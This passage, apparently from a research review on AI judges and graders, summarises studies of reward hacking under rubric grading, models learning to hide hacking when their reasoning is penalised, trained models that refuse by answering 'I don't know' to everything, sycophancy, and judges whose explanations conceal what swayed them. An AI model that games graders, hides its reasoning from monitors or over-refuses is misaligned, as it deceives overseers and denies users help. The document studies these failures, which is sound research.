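Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem. When the grader was a majority vote of five judges, the two models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers, but their mistakes overlapped heavily. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If all the AI graders on a panel tend to reject an unfamiliar method of proof, training against them might likewise teach a reviewer to reject every paper that uses it.

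Grader mistakes with no pattern did much less damage on new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones it would accept. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance. This supports using varied graders, provided that their errors are unrelated.

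Even grading errors with no pattern can encourage hedging, though. Suppose a grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, answering scores c(1 − r) on average. This beats the guaranteed 0.5 for "I don't know" only if c is greater than 0.5/(1 − r). When r is 0.38, the model has to be 81% sure for answering to score better.

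Something like this happened on one set of questions, where the answer key accepted only certain wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Llama then declined to answer 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced a model that answered "I don't know" to every question. An AI reviewer whose graders often reject sound verdicts might similarly learn to recommend "major revisions" for every paper, which is equivalent to always giving a score of 6.

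Training also passed on very little of what the graders knew. Even when graders had the answers or knew much more than the model, training corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. Style carried over far more easily. When a grader favoured long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who want to train a habit of checking, but a habit of sounding thorough may spread just as well.

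### Changing the criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of random checking in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet is a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini and costs about 20 times as much, and it was not used in training.

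When every criterion counted at every step, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers rose at first. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" without adding much content.

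In other runs, the researchers dropped a random part of the list at each step. They scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. The table compares dropping nothing with dropping about half the criteria.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Sonnet's score at its peak | Sonnet's score, steps 400–600 | GPT-4o-mini's score on the full training list |
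|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

The last column shows what we would expect from the example of the ten checks. Only about half the criteria counted at any step, but the model satisfied nearly the whole list because any criterion might count next time.

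But the list of criteria and the judge stayed the same, so a trick that fooled GPT-4o-mini still earned a reward about half the time. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Sonnet's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Across three model sizes and two dropout rates, dropping criteria raised Sonnet's score late in training in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The medical gains are small, and some may be due to chance.

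Yang and colleagues also explain why the effect is limited. On average, random dropping reduces every criterion's influence by the same proportion, and their training method cancels out a uniform reduction, so any benefit must come from the noise that dropping adds.

Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points because of a single criterion worth 4, and another does so because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads shrink to 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the single-criterion lead and 1 for the four-criterion lead. The model therefore gets a less consistent reward for an answer that relies on one trick, and may learn the trick more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have established it.

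Criteria that look different may also reward the same thing. If three criteria reward clear organisation and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes that reward half the time, and it gave better results in both subjects at every model size. In the medical runs, however, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

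### Graders that took no part in training

Without Sonnet's scores, Yang and colleagues would have seen steady improvement. Hiding the criteria from the model would not have prevented the problem, because the model gradually learns them from the rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model saw only the user's question during training, and only the grader saw the criteria. Yang and colleagues report that the training grader's scores there also diverged from a stronger judge's.

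Testing the model on new questions does not reveal the problem if the same grader scores them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), scores on held-out questions rose along with scores on the training questions, which suggests the model had not simply memorised answers. But the same judge scored both sets, and the researchers had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of people or other judges. Yang and colleagues' model would also have passed this test, since GPT-4o-mini gave it increasingly high scores on questions outside its training set.

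A new grader may also be too similar to the old one to show how much training has harmed the model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge from the training grader's own model family rated the trained model 17.7 points higher than the untrained one for coverage, but 8.2 points lower on criteria written by physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, found a gain of only 5.5 points for coverage and a loss of 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria, more than three times the loss the related judge found.

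For the untrained model, the related judge accepted but DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training, that share was between 44% and 46% in three separate runs. A difference in leniency between the judges would not explain the increase on its own, because it would affect the untrained model as well. The model seems to have learned to satisfy judges related to the training grader in ways that did not satisfy an unrelated judge.

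Developers can change the criteria and the users between training and testing, as well as the judge. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, used Qwen3-8B as the judge in training. Its main test used Llama-3.3-70B, criteria held out from training, and users from other countries. A model that does well after all three changes has probably learned something general, although a poor result would not show which change was responsible. The larger judge scored 1,000 of about 50,000 test cases, which was enough to estimate the average to within about 0.03. A grader that is too expensive for training may therefore still be affordable for testing.

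### Looking for the likeliest fault

Random tests may leave a reviewer free to skip whatever is hardest to check. Suppose that one of the ten points takes 3 units of effort to check instead of 1. With two random tests worth 10 units of reward each, checking that point earns 2 on average, which is less than the effort required, so the reviewer will skip it. If the grader looks for the reviewer's weakest point, the reviewer loses 10 by skipping the check, so the check becomes worthwhile. The reviewer now maximises its reward on the worst criterion instead of its average reward across all criteria.

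*RLAC* (2025) applies this idea to writing. One model writes a short biography, and a second model, the critic, picks a claim that is likely to be wrong. An outside check based on Wikipedia determines whether the claim is true. The writer earns 1 if it is true, the critic earns 1 if it is false, and the other model earns 0. The writer can't predict which claim the critic will pick, but it can avoid losing by making only true claims.

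After this training, 88.9% of the facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, up from 65.3% before. A rival method that checked every claim during training reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The model outperformed the rival partly by stating fewer facts. Its biographies contained fewer false facts (3.0 against 3.8) but also slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1). The researchers tested the model on people who did not appear in its training, but they used the same fact checker for training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the checker's weaknesses would also have scored well.

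The critic is an AI reviewer, and it gets no reward for a complaint that the outside check rejects. But it must always name a suspect claim, so it never practices approving sound work. Training it to tell sound work from flawed work would require letting it answer that nothing is wrong and rewarding it when that is true. The outside check is also hard to reproduce in reviewing, where a developer often cannot quickly find out whether an objection is correct.

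### Scoring the reasoning itself

A mistake at Google shows one danger of rewarding self-critical reasoning directly, which requires grading what a model writes while it thinks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

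The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

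In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A developer can instead show the grader an AI reviewer's verdict and the faults it names, but keep the reasoning behind them confidential, like the written thoughts of Tetlock's subjects.

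## The case for changing the review procedure instead of the motive

In Tetlock's account, people who face an unknown audience think carefully because they want to keep others' respect and have no easier way to do it. An editor has to rely on that motive, since nobody can set how long a human reviewer thinks. The developer of an AI reviewer can often control this directly, because many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The developer also decides what the model reads and what it must write down before giving a verdict.

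One sceptical view of accountability for AI is that a developer can change the review procedure directly, by raising the reasoning setting, requiring a list of objections before the verdict, and deleting other people's opinions from the input. Telling the model to expect an interview could at best have the same effect indirectly, through a concern for reputation that the model may not have. Even if the model has that concern, deleting a misleading opinion is more reliable than giving the model a reason to resist it.

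### One experiment with both approaches

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tried both approaches in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop, and filed a report on it. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record, and ran every case again without the fault. The agents used GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another.

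The wording test addressed motive by telling some agents that they were individually responsible for flagging anomalies and others that everyone shared the responsibility. People often do less when they think somebody else will act, so Arslan preregistered the prediction that the gap between the two wordings would grow as more companies shared the six steps. It did not grow in either model. The estimates were +1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude, and neither differed reliably from zero.

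Individual responsibility did have a smaller effect, which Arslan had not preregistered. It raised the agents' discrimination by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude, but the gain depended on which of Arslan's three wordings the agents read. The most emphatic wording, which called the responsibility "yours alone", raised discrimination by more than 9 points in both models. With the other two, Claude gained 5.2 and 2.8 points, while GPT-4.1 Mini gained only 0.8 and 1.4, which could be chance.

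A control condition makes it harder to attribute the effect to a sense of duty. In that condition, the same wording assigned individual or shared responsibility for keeping documentation, and individual responsibility lowered discrimination by almost 5 points in both models. The wording may have mainly directed the agents' attention. No version mentioned a person who would question the agent afterwards, so the experiment tested responsibility, and accountability only indirectly.

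For the procedural test, another model, Qwen3-30B, audited the agents' reports and named the step where the fault had entered. An agent that raised an alarm could include a line stating which step it suspected. Arslan deleted that line and left the agent's observations in place.

| Agents | True origin among the agents' suggestions? | Auditor's accuracy with the line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
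| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had all missed the true origin, the auditor named one of the steps they had wrongly suspected in 94% of cases. It therefore did far worse than picking one of the five possible steps at random, which would be right 20% of the time. On the same cases, it reached 60.3% accuracy when it read the original documents instead of the agents' reports. The auditor behaved much like a reviewer who adopts the editor's opinion, although the agents were its sources, not its audience.

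The auditor also repeated the agents' false alarms. When Arslan told it that there might be no fault, it accused nobody in 7,996 fault-free cases where the agents had stayed silent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini's agents and 62.6% with Claude's.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. On GPT-4.1 Mini's misleading reports, deleting the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second setting, a chain of software vendors, Qwen's accuracy on such reports rose from 6.8% to 54.5%.

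These gains are much larger than those from the responsibility wording, but they can't be compared directly because the wording was meant to help agents notice faults, while the deletion was meant to help an auditor trace them. The 41-point gain also covers only the cases where the deleted line was misleading. Arslan did not test whether an auditor that expected questions would have avoided being misled by the line.

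### When deleting an opinion pays

The deletion has a cost, because the agents' suggestions were sometimes right. Arslan expresses the net effect on accuracy as

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct)

where P(wrong) is the share of cases in which the suggestions leave out the true origin, P(correct) is the share in which they include it, and each Δ on the right is the change in accuracy in those cases.

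Suppose deleting the line gains an auditor 41.2 points when the suggestions are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are correct, as with GPT-4.1 Mini's agents. If the suggestions are wrong in 40% of cases, the deletion adds 0.4 × 41.2 − 0.6 × 14.7 = 7.7 points. If they are wrong in only 10%, it subtracts 9.1 points. The effects cancel out at about 26%, so an owner who can use cases with known answers to estimate how often the suggestions are wrong can decide whether to delete the line.

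The break-even point will differ in other settings. Deleting the line did no clear harm in the software setting, whereas one of the stronger auditors lost 30 points on GPT-4.1 Mini's correct suggestions. The formula gives a gain of 18.6 points across the two groups of GPT-4.1 Mini cases, but Arslan reports that overall accuracy rose only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figure must cover a different set of cases or count some answers differently.

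Authors' explanations can mislead a reviewer, just as other agents' conclusions can. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade misled the judges no more than plain ones did, so a developer who screens out only manipulative explanations won't fix most of the problem.

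### Setting the effort directly

The sceptical view also assumes that a developer can make a model judge more carefully by having it reason more. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by switching reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models that had to pick the better of two answers. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult conversations. When the researchers added that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the model was also more consistent with reasoning (91.8%) than without it (86.6%).

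On safety questions, though, a written rubric helped more than reasoning. Reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, while the rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50% on difficult conversations, no better than guessing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. Reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and coding, where they have to check individual steps, and sometimes made them worse on safety and factual knowledge. In some of the failures, the reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. Tetlock and Boettger's students did much the same when they tried to infer Robert's grades from his tennis.

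Extra reasoning may change very little for capable models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on which of 200 proofs should pass stayed at 84.0% when it used about four times as much reasoning as its default, at four times the cost. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were 96.5% accurate with default effort and 96.4% with low effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tested judges of computer-operating agents, found that more effort usually helped but often made the judges worse at telling whether a goal was feasible.

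These results weaken the idea that a developer can simply increase a model's diligence, and they weaken the case for an accountability instruction even more. If Gemini marks proofs no better after four times as much reasoning, an instruction that only makes it reason longer will not help either. To be useful, the instruction would have to change what the model checks for.

Effort may matter more when the judge is used to train another model. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that had learned to reason at greater length agreed more often with a stronger judge, and models trained against them were less likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

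### Collecting the evidence before the verdict

A reviewer can also reason at length to defend a verdict it has already reached, as people do when they have taken a stand and expect to have to justify it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for this in five small models that compared summaries. In most of their tests, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the sensible verdict was a tie. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program, then told the judging model that the labels were reversed.

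Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases after the correction. Under another procedure, judges first collected quotations on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then scored the summaries using only those quotations. They changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases.

Naming the four criteria without first fixing the evidence worked badly. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9% to 14% of verdicts shifted toward it under this version, compared with 4% to 11% under the brief explanation and at most 2% under the fixed notes. A criterion such as completeness may give a judge a seemingly legitimate reason to prefer the longer text. However, the published instructions for this version put the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have reasoned before deciding.

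Tapwal and colleagues' main tests favor any procedure that produces ties. Without labels, judges with fixed notes correctly called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, but a useless judge that called every pair a tie would have scored higher. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. It shows that fixed notes make a judge harder to sway, but not how well such a judge finds real differences.

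Asking a judge to explain itself is a weaker safeguard, because the explanation may leave out what decided the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (*The Judge Who Never Admits*, 2026) had six older models choose between pairs of answers, with one answer dated 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned dates. On creative writing, where age should matter less, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned dates either.

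Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates more often, in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. The models had to choose before explaining, so the explanation could not have changed the choice. A developer who wants the dates to have no influence can remove them from the input.

### Turning the author's claim into a question

Some opinions are hard to remove because they are part of the request. A programmer who writes "this change is safe to release" tells the reviewer both what to look at and what to conclude. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a way to separate the two. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, they wrote 40 questions on topics such as health and relationships, and rephrased each as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5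 answered every version, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Sycophancy was almost absent in responses to questions, higher in responses to statements, and higher still when the user expressed belief or conviction. The researchers then compared three remedies: telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic", telling it to restate the user's claim as a question before answering, and having a separate model restate the claim so that the answering model received only the question.

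Their published estimates imply that the plain instruction cut the odds of an answer scoring above any given level by 46%. Restating the claim in the same conversation cut them by 62%, and using a separate model, so that the answering model never saw the claim, cut them by 81%. This last method resembles Arslan's deletion. The results are the most direct comparison in these studies between telling a model how to behave and changing what it works on.

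The result may not carry over fully to reviewing. The questions had no correct answers, so lower sycophancy did not necessarily mean better judgment, and Dubois and colleagues say that the effect of the rewriting on factual accuracy still needs to be tested. A neutral question also contains less to agree with, which probably lowers the sycophancy score by itself. And a claim can contain information the reviewer needs. If the programmer wrote that the change is safe "because the input is never zero", the question should ask whether the input can be zero.

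### Faults that nobody foresaw

The main reply to the sceptic is that people can only design these procedures for problems they have thought of. Arslan could delete the misleading line because it was clear which line contained the agents' conclusions. A reviewer who expects unpredictable questions might search more widely, and so find faults that are not on any checklist.

Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had AI judges review security reports on 12 invented computer systems, and wrote six yes-or-no checks for each system. A judge given these checks caught all 60 reports with the kinds of flaws the researchers had planned for, and passed 97% of the correct reports. It caught none of the 12 reports that left out a real weakness the checks did not cover.

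A different checklist caught all 12. A model drafted it, then revised it after seeing 36 reports marked as right or wrong. The revision added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system's inventory. This checklist passed only 83% of correct reports, but all the wrongful rejections came from checks left over from the first draft, not from the open question.

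So a procedure can include a search for unforeseen faults, and the judge in this experiment didn't need a critic to carry it out. But the judge had a full inventory to compare the report with, while a reviewer of a mathematical proof has no list of everything that could be wrong with it.

Open questions are also easily lost when a checklist is revised. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus to improve the checklist, it deleted the open question for nearly every system, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". After four rounds of these revisions, the judge caught 25% of the unforeseen omissions in one run and 8% in another.

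Telling a judge to look for omissions can also make it flag sound reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges looked for errors in chains of reasoning. With a general instruction, they caught 31% of the cases where a necessary premise was missing. A list of error types raised this to 79% without adding false alarms. An instruction to look specifically for omissions raised it to 90%, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%. The gap between the detection rate for omissions and the false alarm rate therefore fell from about 59 points to 40, and the judges also became worse at catching other errors.

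The second half of the reply claims that expecting a critic would prompt a wider search, but there is no direct evidence of this for AI reviewers. Researchers have tried telling models that they are being monitored, which did not reliably make them more accurate, and none of those experiments hid a fault outside the scope of the instructions. The evidence for people is also indirect. Tetlock and Kim's accountable subjects predicted strangers' answers more accurately, but they were not searching anyone's work for errors.

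Leaving a model free to look for anything is not enough. When Asgari and colleagues gave their judges no checklist and asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every correct report, but it also passed every report that left out one of the planted findings.
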